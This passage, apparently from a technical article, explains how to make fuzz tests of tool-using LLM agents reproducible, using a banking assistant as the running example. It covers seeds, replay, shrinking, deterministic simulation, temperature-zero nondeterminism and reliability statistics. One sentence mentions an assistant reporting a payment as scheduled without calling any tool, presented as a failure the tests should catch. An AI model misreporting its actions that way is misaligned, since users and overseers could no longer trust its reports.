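        "amount": pick(rng, [20, 50, 120]),
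        "day": pick(rng, ["today", "on Friday", "on 4 December"]),
    }
    template = pick(rng, ["Send {name} {amount} euros {day}",
                          "{name} gets {amount} euros from me {day}"])
    style = pick(rng, ["plain", "hurried", "indirect"])
    return intent, template.format(**intent), style

def make_fault(case, tool, nth_call):
    rng = stream(case, FAULT, TOOL_ID[tool], nth_call)
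    return pick(rng, [None, None, None, "lost_reply", "false_success"])
```

The `style` is an instruction for the language model that rewords the request. `make_case(417)` rebuilds the request without generating the 416 before it, and ten machines can share the cases in any order. An extra random choice in case 3 now affects only case 3.

NumPy hashes the list of numbers into a starting state, so a small change to any of them gives an unrelated sequence. Adding the case number to the master seed would be simpler, but NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation* labels this kind of addition unsafe. Case 2 of a campaign with master seed 12345 would have the same seed as case 1 of a campaign with master seed 12346. If each campaign had 1,000 cases, they would share 999, so the second would test almost nothing new. With hashing, the chance that any two of a million sequences match is about 2⁻⁸⁸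 by NumPy's estimate, which is small enough to ignore.

Including the version makes a changed generator produce a completely new set of cases, so nobody confuses the new case 417 with the old one. To rebuild the old case, the tester needs both the old code and the old seed. *Random Fuzzy Thoughts* (2023), a post from the makers of the TigerBeetle database, also states that reproducing a test takes two numbers, the seed and the identifier of the code version.

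The fault schedule needs the same treatment, because the number of tool calls depends on the agent's behaviour. If the middleware took a number from a single sequence for each call, a second lookup of Maria would change the fault in the payment that follows. `make_fault` avoids this by using the tool's name and how many times the agent has called it. The first `transfer_funds` call in case 417 always gets the same fault, however many lookups come before it.

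This doesn't help if the agent takes a different route and never makes the faulty call. TigerBeetle had a similar problem with simulated networks, where a small change to the program changes which messages it sends. The post suggests describing a fault by a condition instead of a position. For the bank, the condition might be "lose the reply to the first payment after a successful lookup".

### What to store besides the seed

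Everything in this table can change while the seed stays the same:

| Item | What might change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Generator code | The seed selects another name or amount | The code version and the versions of its libraries |
| Tool schemas and descriptions | The model chooses another tool | The exact text sent to the model |
| Prompts | The agent asks a question instead of acting | The system message and the rewording instructions |
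| Model | The provider replaces it with a newer version | The exact version and the settings sent |
| Clock | "Friday" means another date | A simulated date and time |
| Initial data | The address book now has two Marias | A copy to restore before each case |
| Tool responses | A search returns newer results | Every response, before and after any injected fault |

The clock affects the oracle as well as the agent. "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday" means 4 December if the simulated date is 2 December, but 11 December if the harness uses the real date and the test is rerun the following Monday. If the oracle still checks for 4 December, it will fail a correct agent.

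A library update can change the numbers a seed produces, which is easy to overlook. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* promises the same sequence only for the same calls on the same build, environment and machine, and new versions may change how some functions use the random numbers. Python changed its `randrange` function because, as a maintainer explains on Python's bug tracker, the old method didn't spread its numbers evenly enough, so an old seed now often gives different results.

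The safest way to preserve a failing case is therefore to save the finished request, its intended arguments and its faults, along with the numbers that produced them. This is essential when a language model does the rewording, because a hosted model may return different text for the same prompt and random seed, and the provider may eventually withdraw the model. Even a tiny difference can matter. In the earlier example, changing "my lunch" to "our lunch" changed the correct payment. The saved text should be the exact version that passed the intent check.

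A recording can also lose or misstate what happened. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 runs of agents on made-up financial tasks. The logs for the Claude models listed a temperature (a setting for how random the output is) of zero, although the requests did not set one. When an agent's decision changed between runs, the harness rewrote the log with empty tool outputs, removing the evidence from the cases someone would want to investigate.

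Traces from a real bank also contain names and account numbers. The harness should replace these consistently before saving anything. If AC-2041 became one identifier in the lookup and another in the payment, a correct run would look like a payment to the wrong account.

### Regenerating, replaying and rerunning

A tester can repeat a case in three ways, which provide different evidence:

| Method | What runs again | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
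|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the input | The fuzzer's generator | What the user asked for, and whether the test was fair | Whether the agent fails again |
| Replay the model's recorded responses | The code around the model | Whether that code now handles those responses properly | Whether the model would still give them |
| Rerun the live model | The whole agent | How often the agent fails on this case now | Why the original run failed, if the failure doesn't return |

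Replay can test a fix to a tool. Suppose the model once requested a payment of 500 euros instead of 50, and the bank now requires confirmation above 200. The harness can run the recorded call through the new `transfer_funds` code and check that it asks for confirmation.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, call this cut-point replay. Their software records every model call, tool call and routing decision. The tester then chooses which to run with new code and which to take from the recording. They tried it on six small incidents, such as a refund whose amount came from the order number. In all six, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. When every step came from the recording, the repaired code failed too, because the tool never ran and the recording still contained the unsafe result.

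They also made 192 small changes to the code of the repaired tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference for the recorded input, such as changing "greater than" to "at least" for a limit that the input far exceeded. The other 31 changed only details that the tests were designed not to check, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. A recording covers only one input, so a tester would need direct fuzzing to check values close to the limit. The models in all six incidents were simulated, so the experiment tests the replay method but doesn't show how well it works with a real model.

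Replay can't test a new prompt, because the harness would supply the 500-euro call recorded with the old prompt whatever the new one contained. Replay also gets difficult once new code changes the conversation. If the tool now asks for confirmation, the model's next recorded message, "The payment is scheduled", no longer fits. Chawla and Koul ran the final model step live in their tests for this reason. Their tool reports an error if the agent makes a different number of recorded calls of one kind, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of the calls.

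Replaying recorded tool responses to a live model suits tests of fault handling. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) saves the responses from a normal run, then repeats the run with one response altered. The agent gets the saved responses as long as it makes the same calls as before. When it makes a different call, the harness switches to the real tools. If those aren't available, the harness needs another way to handle calls with no saved response, such as returning an error that the tester can distinguish from an agent failure.

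Rerunning a live model gives a rate of agreement with the original run, not a yes or no. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports the share of actions that match the original run and doesn't claim to reproduce it exactly. The tester also has to decide what counts as a match. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For the banking assistant, comparing only tool names would flag an extra lookup that may be harmless and miss a change of account number, which never is.

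### Shrinking a failing case

Random cases often contain details that have nothing to do with the failure. Shrinking removes them by trying simpler versions of the case and keeping those that still fail. Hypothesis, a widely used Python testing library, does this automatically.

*Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains how Hypothesis simplifies a failing input. Hypothesis records the random choices that produced the input, simplifies those choices, and runs the generator again, instead of editing the input directly. It prefers a shorter list of choices, and between two lists of equal length it prefers the one with the smaller number at the first place where they differ.

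In the same payment generator, the first byte sets the number of payments, and each payment takes two more. Suppose the bank's software crashes on any payment above 40 euros:

| Stored bytes | Payments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 7, 0, 4, 2, 8 | 80 euros to Jonas, 50 to Maria, 90 to Aisha | Crash |
| 0, 1, 7 | 80 euros to Jonas | Crash, so keep it |
| 0, 0, 7 | 80 euros to Maria | Crash, so keep it |
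| 0, 0, 3 | 40 euros to Maria | No crash, so go back |
| 0, 0, 4 | 50 euros to Maria | Crash, so keep it |

No simpler list causes the crash. The developer can now see that neither the number of payments nor the name matters, and that the problem starts somewhere above 40 euros.

The generator builds every reduced case, so each one is an input that the fuzzer could have produced. This is particularly useful for agents. If a shrinker deleted words from "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday", it might remove "on Friday", and the correct behaviour would then be to ask for a date. A shrinker that changes the generator's choices gets a new intended payment with each new request. The tester can try the plain template first to see whether the failure occurs without the model's rewording.

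Shrinking usually stops at a case that it can't improve with small changes, which may not be the simplest one overall. MacIver (2020) discusses a test with three whole numbers. Different runs of Hypothesis shrank them to (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354), of which the second is probably the simplest. Two shrunken cases that look different may therefore come from the same fault, so a tester who counts each as a separate fault may overcount.

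A live model makes shrinking slower and less reliable. If a simpler case fails in half of its runs, three runs will miss the failure one time in eight, and the shrinker will wrongly reject the case. Li and colleagues' fuzzer does 14 runs a minute, so trying 100 candidates three times each would take over 20 minutes. The shrinker should also check that each simpler case produces the same type of failure as the original. Otherwise, it could reduce a case that causes a payment to the wrong person to one that only causes a needless lookup.

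TigerBeetle describes a simple way to shrink a fault schedule. The simulator takes its random choices from a limited supply of bytes and stops injecting faults when the bytes run out. The tester then searches for the smallest supply that still triggers the failure. For the banking assistant, this could show that one lost reply is enough to cause the failure without the later faults.

### How Hypothesis saves failures

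Hypothesis has several ways to repeat a failure, and some last longer than others. It saves failing inputs in a local database and tries them first on the next run. Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* warns that an upgrade or an edit to the test can invalidate these entries. Hypothesis can also print a failure as a short code that a colleague can paste into the test, but the code may stop working in another version of Hypothesis. For a permanent test, the documentation recommends writing out the input with `@example`. Hypothesis then runs that input every time but doesn't shrink it.

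A developer can also fix the random seed. Hypothesis' *Reproducing failures* says that a test will then try the same actions, except where something outside the library varies, such as timing. With the `derandomize` setting, Hypothesis computes the seed from the test, so every run tries the same inputs. The Hypothesis settings guide notes that such tests are less likely to find new faults.

### Simulating everything around a coding agent

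Deterministic simulation testing extends this control to a program's surroundings. The harness runs the real program but replaces its clock, network and other sources of variation with simulated versions that it controls. *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickström, 2025) applies the method to Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Users had reported corrupted conversations and an agent that seemed to run forever, and such problems were nearly impossible to reproduce by hand.

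The tests ran the part of Amp that manages a conversation. A simulated user sent messages, cancelled, resumed or waited at random. The harness also simulated responses from the tools and the model, and added errors and delays to both. A fake clock controlled when each piece of waiting code ran. At the end, the harness approved any tool calls still waiting for permission and moved the clock forward until nothing was left to do. It then checked that the agent was idle and that the conversation data was valid.

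After about a week's work, the tests had found these problems:

- Amp started running tools before the model had finished sending its list of tool calls. The results could end up split across messages, after which Anthropic's service rejected every further request in that conversation. A user had already reported this one.
- A user message that arrived at the wrong moment could split the results in the same way.
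- If the user rejected a tool call made by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts), the subagent might never finish. Wickström confirmed that this left the real product showing an endless loading symbol.
- A tool call waiting for permission could resume and then not stop properly when the user cancelled. The cause was still unknown when the post appeared, but the failure was fully repeatable.

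The tests also showed that an earlier fix for an infinite loop had missed a case. Most of the bugs appeared within a second, but the cancellation bug took about a minute.

These are all faults in the software around the model. Because the model's responses are simulated, the tests don't check whether Amp chooses the right tool or understands a request. They also don't cover faults in the real tools or model responses that the simulation doesn't produce. But few of these bugs would be easy to find with a live model, because they depend on exact timing and a live run takes seconds or minutes.

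When a test fails, Amp's harness saves the random bytes used to generate it, rather than a seed, and prints them in a command that repeats the failure. Wickström chose this partly so that a later version could change or shrink the bytes, as Hypothesis does with its recorded choices.

### When repeated campaigns find different bugs

A fuzzing campaign can vary between runs even when one random seed is fixed. *ToFu* set a random seed for its two language-model steps and saved their output, then ran its 60-second campaign three times. The runs reported 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, a difference of only about 2%.

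The lists of bugs differed much more. Only 342 candidates appeared in all three runs. *ToFu* reports that, for any two runs, 75% to 81% of the candidates found by at least one were found by both, so each run found roughly 45 to 60 candidates that another missed. Among the types of bug, the count for path traversal stayed between 100 and 102, whereas connections to forbidden addresses rose from 38 to 46 and reflected output fell from 207 to 189.

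*ToFu* attributes the variation to the coverage-guided search. The paper doesn't mention a fixed random seed for the search, so a tester might remove some of the variation by setting one. The 60-second limit would still cause differences, because a busier computer makes fewer calls in that time. A campaign that stops after a fixed number of calls is easier to repeat.

A developer who changes a tool and runs the campaign again may take a bug's absence as proof of a fix. With this much variation, a bug can easily disappear without any change to the code. To check the fix, the developer should resend the saved call that exposed the bug.

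### Fixed and fresh seeds

A fixed set of cases suits regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Made of Bugs' *Two kinds of testing* points out that discovering a new bug can be a nuisance during regression testing. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake and a random test exposes an old payment bug, the developer has to deal with the bug before the correction can go in.

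But a fixed set of requests can't reveal failures that only other requests trigger. Suppose one request in 1,000 makes the agent fail every time. A fixed set of 200 has an 18% chance of including such a request, however often the tester runs it. If the tester generates 200 new requests each night instead, the chance of including at least one within 30 nights is more than 99%. Developers may also adjust a prompt until the agent passes the fixed cases, without making it any better at others.

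Most practical advice is to do both, at different times. In *The pain of randomized testing*, MacIver (2015) suggested running Hypothesis separately in a "fuzzer mode" because nobody would expect a fuzzer to run as part of the tests for each code change. The blog Scattered Thoughts describes keeping a server that continuously fuzzes the latest code, and occasionally copying its collection of inputs into the regular tests. Amp does a short run for every build and a longer one each night.

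Saved requests are better than a fixed seed for the regular tests because they stay the same when the generator changes. The nightly run can draw a new master seed and record it before the first case. When two versions of the agent are being compared, both should get the same new seed. Otherwise, one version might do worse only because it received harder requests.

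## Variation that comes from the model

A tester who has saved the seed or the request can give the agent the same input twice, but the model may still respond differently. It might schedule Maria's payment correctly nine times and choose the wrong Friday the tenth time.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes a tool call one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score for every token that could come next. The server converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the choice favours high scores:

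P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers all the possible tokens. Suppose the banking assistant has written `date="2026-12-` and only two continuations are plausible: 04, which is right, and 11, which is a week late. If the score for 04 is higher by 2, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | 04 | 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
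| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the server takes the token with the highest score instead. The agent can still be wrong, since it would choose the wrong Friday every time if 11 had the higher score.

Setting the temperature to zero can even make an agent perform worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With the simpler of two harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at its usual temperature and at zero. A tester who sets the temperature to zero for repeatability may therefore be testing an agent that performs differently from the one customers use.

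### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

- **(1,000 + 4) + 4:** 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
- **1,000 + (4 + 4):** the two 4s make 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

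A model computes token scores from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order changes the scores slightly. At temperature zero, this can change which token is chosen only when the two best tokens have almost the same score, which is more likely to happen at least once in a long answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. It shows that a common explanation for the changing order, that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong.

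The main cause is batching, in which a server handles requests from several users together to use its chips efficiently. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several cores to keep them busy, then add the partial sums. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which a tester can't control.

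Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions.

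Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. It is slower because the software can no longer split each sum in whichever way is fastest. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

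### Batch-invariant modes in serving software

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added such modes. SGLang's came within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the mode slowed the server by about 34% on average, and recommends it mainly for debugging. In one set of 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the new mode gave only one. The new mode also accepts a random seed with each request, which makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero. At the time, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

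By November 2026, vLLM's batch-invariant mode covered far more models and chips. *Batch Invariance* lists tests on large models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and says the mode supports many Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. According to an earlier version of the page, the mode required one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. But the mode is still in beta and is off by default.

Batch-invariant mode also doesn't always work. In *Batch-invariance* (2025), Yang, In and Zhang tried vLLM's first implementation on several small models, and none was batch invariant on their machines. They didn't test the model that the developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11, 2026) describes one of vLLM's own tests that relied on the mode and failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chips. A tester should therefore check the mode on the actual model and hardware by sending the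 same request many times while the server is busy with others.

Even a perfectly repeatable model may respond differently if a tool result changes, such as when `transfer_funds` returns a new transaction number on every run. The harness therefore still needs the saved tool responses.

### What providers' seed settings promise

A tester who uses a hosted model can't turn on a batch-invariant mode and is limited to the settings the provider offers. Some providers accept a random seed for sampling, but the seed fixes only the random numbers. If the batch has changed the probabilities slightly, the same random number can select a different token.

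OpenAI's early guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings, and the system fingerprint (a code that identifies the server's configuration) all matched. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, offers only a "best effort" and marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* points out that Responses has no seed setting.

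Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns in *Reproducible output* that responses still vary fairly often when the seed and fingerprint both match, especially when the limit on output length is high. LangChain's documentation for Google's models also describes the seed as a best effort without a guarantee.

### How one token changes a tool call

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. In two runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then the runs diverged:

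1. The first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the second with "Let me check the Django source code".
2. The first run's opening tool call searched a single file. The second run's call searched the whole folder.
3. The two searches returned different text, which became part of the model's input.
4. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second examined the code more widely and succeeded.

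The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and nothing about them suggests that one would lead to a failure. Setting the temperature to zero made runs diverge later but did not stop them from diverging. With DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero.

The same could happen to the banking assistant before it has called any tool. If its reasoning begins "I need Maria's account", it will probably look up the account next. If it begins "I need to schedule a payment", the model may go straight to `transfer_funds` and have to guess the account identifier.

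### Agents repeated on identical tasks

Agents tend to vary more in the arguments they use than in which tools they call. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that requires identical replies would nearly always fail.

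Agents with more consistent tool sequences also completed more tasks. The more consistent half of the model-task combinations had a success rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the rest. Consistency in the arguments didn't predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. That is reasonable for search queries and email text, which made up many of the arguments, but it wouldn't be for `transfer_funds`, where a different account, amount or date means a different payment.

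Whole benchmark scores vary too, although much of the luck on individual tasks averages out. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 configurations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results for individual problems changed a lot even though the average was steady. DeepSWE-preview with its own harness solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. The researchers estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

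Stronger models are often more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the causes of system failures, using a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. In three passes on Luna, the Codex agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases, while a second agent solved between 66% and 71%. A single-pass comparison could have put either agent ahead. Between 32% and 36% of the cases had mixed results on Luna, compared with 7% or 8% on Sol.

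Results on difficult tasks still vary widely between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) repeated 108 long professional tasks five times with each of five agent configurations. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks varied between pass, partial success and failure. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

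### How many runs a test needs

If a case fails with probability f each time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A single replay of a case that fails 10% of the time will therefore miss the failure 90% of the time. The table shows how many replays give at least a 95% chance of seeing it:

| Failure rate | Chance that one replay misses it | Replays needed |
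|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

Li and colleagues' fuzzer runs each input three times, which would expose a 10% failure only 27% of the time.

When no run fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the developer changes the prompt and the case then passes 60 times in a row. Solving (1 − f)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives f = 4.9%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. If the case used to fail 10% of the time, 60 passes are strong evidence of an improvement, because the old agent would have passed 60 runs in a row only about once in 550 attempts. But 60 passes are also consistent with an agent that still pays the wrong amount once in every 25 runs.

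This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. The harness has to restore the bank's records before each run, and a stored copy of an earlier response doesn't count as a new run.

Reliability over many uses can be much lower than the success rate suggests. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of succeeding eight times running. Researchers use three measures for this, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compare. For a case with success probability p, they are:

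| Measure | Meaning | Formula | With p = 0.9 and k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt succeeds | p | 90% |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | Over 99.9% |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | pᵏ | 43% |

These formulas apply to one case at a time. An agent with an average success rate of 90% might succeed 90% of the time on every case, which gives an average pass^8 of 43%. Another agent with the same average might always succeed on nine cases out of ten and always fail on the tenth, which gives an average pass^8 of 90%. Unlike the first agent, which is unreliable on every case, the second has a specific fault that a developer can look for.

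Red Hat uses the name pass@k for a different test, which runs each query eight times and passes if the share of correct tool choices reaches a threshold, such as 85%. At that threshold, at least seven of the eight choices must be correct. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time, and so meets the target, would fail 19% of the time, while one that chooses correctly only 70% of the time would pass 26% of the time. Eight runs are enough to detect a badly broken agent but too few to check whether an agent meets an 85% target.

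### Repeating old cases or trying new ones

With a fixed budget, the tester has to choose between more cases and more runs of each case. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

variance = (τ² + w/N) / M

M is the number of cases and N is the number of runs per case. τ² measures how much the true success rate p differs between cases, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the term containing w.

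In one example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the cases and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, the variance between cases (τ²) is 0.0675, and the average variance within a case (w) is 0.16. With a budget of 500 runs, trying 500 cases once each gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, while trying 50 cases ten times each gives 4.1 points. New cases are therefore better for estimating the overall rate. Repeats are necessary when the tester wants to know about a particular case, for instance to check a fix.

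### Comparing two versions of an agent

When both versions run the same seeded cases, the tester can compare their results case by case. Suppose the bank tries a new prompt on 200 cases, running each case once with each version:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 160 | 6 |
| **Old version fails** | 18 | 16 |

The old version passes 166 cases (83%) and the new one 178 (89%). The 176 cases with the same result for both don't favour either version, and the other 24 favour the new one 18 to 6. If the versions were equally good, each of those 24 cases would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2.3% of the time. The new version is therefore probably better. This is McNemar's test. A standard test that ignored the pairs and compared only 83% with 89% would give about 8%, which is much weaker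 evidence.

The table doesn't show which cases the new prompt fixed. Some of the 18 would probably have passed on a second run of the old version, and some of the six may have failed by chance. Before calling one of the six a regression, the tester should repeat that case with both versions.

Detecting small improvements takes many runs. Using the typical variation in their experiments, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole 500-problem benchmark for each agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36. These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The calculation doesn't use pairing, which could reduce the number of runs needed.

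A similar comparison can show whether a new wording really changes an agent's behaviour. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, run the original and the altered request several times each and measure the similarity of the traces within and between the two groups:

difference = similarity within the original runs + similarity within the altered runs − 2 × similarity between them

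Suppose two traces have a similarity of 1 if they call the same tools in the same order and 0 otherwise. The agent pays Maria in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 50% with the new one. Otherwise it asks a question. The expected similarity is 0.68 between two runs with the original wording, 0.50 between two with the new wording, and 0.50 between one of each, so the difference is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the wording had no effect, the expected difference would be zero, however much the agent varied from run to run. With only a few runs, the measured value will fluctuate around zero, so Raj and colleagues average it over many requests before testing it.

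### Why retries hide failures

Some test systems rerun a failed test and accept it if any attempt passes. This stops random failures from holding up a release, but it measures pass@k instead of the success rate users experience. With up to three attempts, an agent that fails 10% of the time passes the test 99.9% of the time, and one that fails half the time passes 87.5% of the time. A developer might therefore not notice for days that a new prompt had raised the failure rate from 10% to 50%. A customer whose money went to the wrong account can't rerun the payment, so the test report should count every attempt.

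Rerunning a case is reasonable when the test equipment failed and the agent never had a fair attempt. Sediqin and colleagues exclude such runs, which they identify by signs such as exhausted credit, a crashed test environment or a run with no tool calls. Excluding runs with no tool calls would be a mistake when testing tool use, because a fuzzer should catch an assistant that reports Maria's payment as scheduled without calling any tool.

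Runs that stop early need the same care. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested a car's infotainment system, running each of six scenarios five times. The runs of a scenario that reached a verdict all reached the same one, and most of the variation came from runs that hit a step limit or ran out of retries. Leaving those runs out would have made the agent look almost perfectly consistent, even though the limits were part of its own software.

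## What the results of a fuzzing campaign measure

The failure rate in a fuzzing campaign doesn't measure how often an agent fails its users. A fuzzer is designed to find failures, so it tries hard requests far more often than users send them. If 30% of its cases fail, that doesn't mean the agent gets nearly a third of users' requests wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows from traditional software engineering the distinction between tests that look for faults, which should favour suspicious cases, and tests that estimate reliability, which need cases that match real use.

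### From 30% of cases to 2% of requests

Suppose a campaign runs 1,000 cases on the banking assistant, and the bank's logs show how often users send each type of request:

| Type of request | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real requests | Rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain payment | 100 | 1 | 1% | 94% | 0.94% |
| Payment with an amount to work out | 400 | 44 | 11% | 5% | 0.55% |
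| Payment that the user corrects partway through | 500 | 255 | 51% | 1% | 0.51% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100% | 2.00% |

The estimated failure rate in use is the sum of the last column, 2%. Reliability engineers call the shares an operational profile. The same agent would have a different failure rate at a bank whose customers often correct themselves.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

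- The shares are right and will stay the same.
- The campaign includes every type of request that users send. A missing type adds nothing to the total, however often it fails.
- Within each type, the tested requests are as hard as the real ones.
- The oracle classifies the runs correctly.
- The agent, its tools and its settings are the same in the test and in use.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. If the fuzzer runs only the most confusing rewordings of each request, all three failure rates will be too high, and reweighting the types won't correct this. The tester would also need to know how often users choose each wording, or sample ordinary requests within each type.

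The shares can be uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates them from a usage log and carries the uncertainty through to the result. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real usage data, so it used the sizes of benchmark datasets instead. Zhao cites that paper's results for GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The average would be 87% if users sent nine easier questions for every harder one, and 59% if the proportions were reversed.

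Even if all the assumptions hold, the 2% is imprecise. The rate for plain payments comes from one failure in 100 cases, which gives a 95% interval from almost zero to 5.4%. That uncertainty alone puts the total between about 1% and 6%. The fuzzer used only a tenth of its cases on the requests that make up 94% of use, which is sensible for finding faults but gives a poor estimate of reliability.

### Grouping failures by cause

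The 255 failures in the third row may all have one cause, such as a system message that doesn't tell the agent to use the user's latest instruction. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) measured this kind of overcounting on cxxfilt, a tool that decodes names in compiled programs. The fuzzer AFL used coverage to classify 57,142 crashing inputs as unique. Klees and colleagues then applied cxxfilt's later patches, grouped the inputs by which patch stopped the crash, and found that nine patches accounted for all of them.

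They also tried grouping crashes by the functions that were running when the program crashed. This still split each bug into about 46 groups on average, and about 16% of a bug's groups also contained crashes from another bug. A tester who kept one crash from each group could therefore overcount some bugs and miss others.

An agent that pays the wrong amount doesn't crash, but its trace allows a similar method:

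1. Find the first step where the trace departs from the intended behaviour.
2. Record the tool, the argument and the kind of mistake, such as "`transfer_funds`, `date`, one week late".
3. Group the failures with the same record.
4. Fix the suspected cause of one group and rerun all the failures, several times each, with both the old and the new agent.

The fourth step matters because the records don't always show what caused a failure. A payment may be a week late because the model misread "Friday" or because the harness gave it the wrong date. Conversely, one missing instruction could cause wrong amounts in some cases and wrong recipients in others. Rerunning the old agent as well shows how many failures disappear by chance.

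A change to a prompt is less precise evidence than a patch, since it can affect unrelated behaviour. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, edited agents' skill files to emphasise only the instructions that the agent had broken, then ran each failed task three more times. On average, 16% of the tasks then succeeded. Some might have succeeded on a rerun without the change, and the low figure suggests that most failures had another cause or needed a stronger fix.

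The number of causes doesn't measure reliability either. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### Coverage measures for agents

A campaign that finds few failures may have tested the agent thoroughly or tried much the same thing 1,000 times. Code coverage can help distinguish these for the software around the model. Xiong and colleagues found that existing tests exercised every outcome of 38% of the conditions that handle tool actions, but only 18% of those that depend on text the model generated. For the agent's choices, a tester needs other measures:

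| Measure | What counts as new for the banking assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
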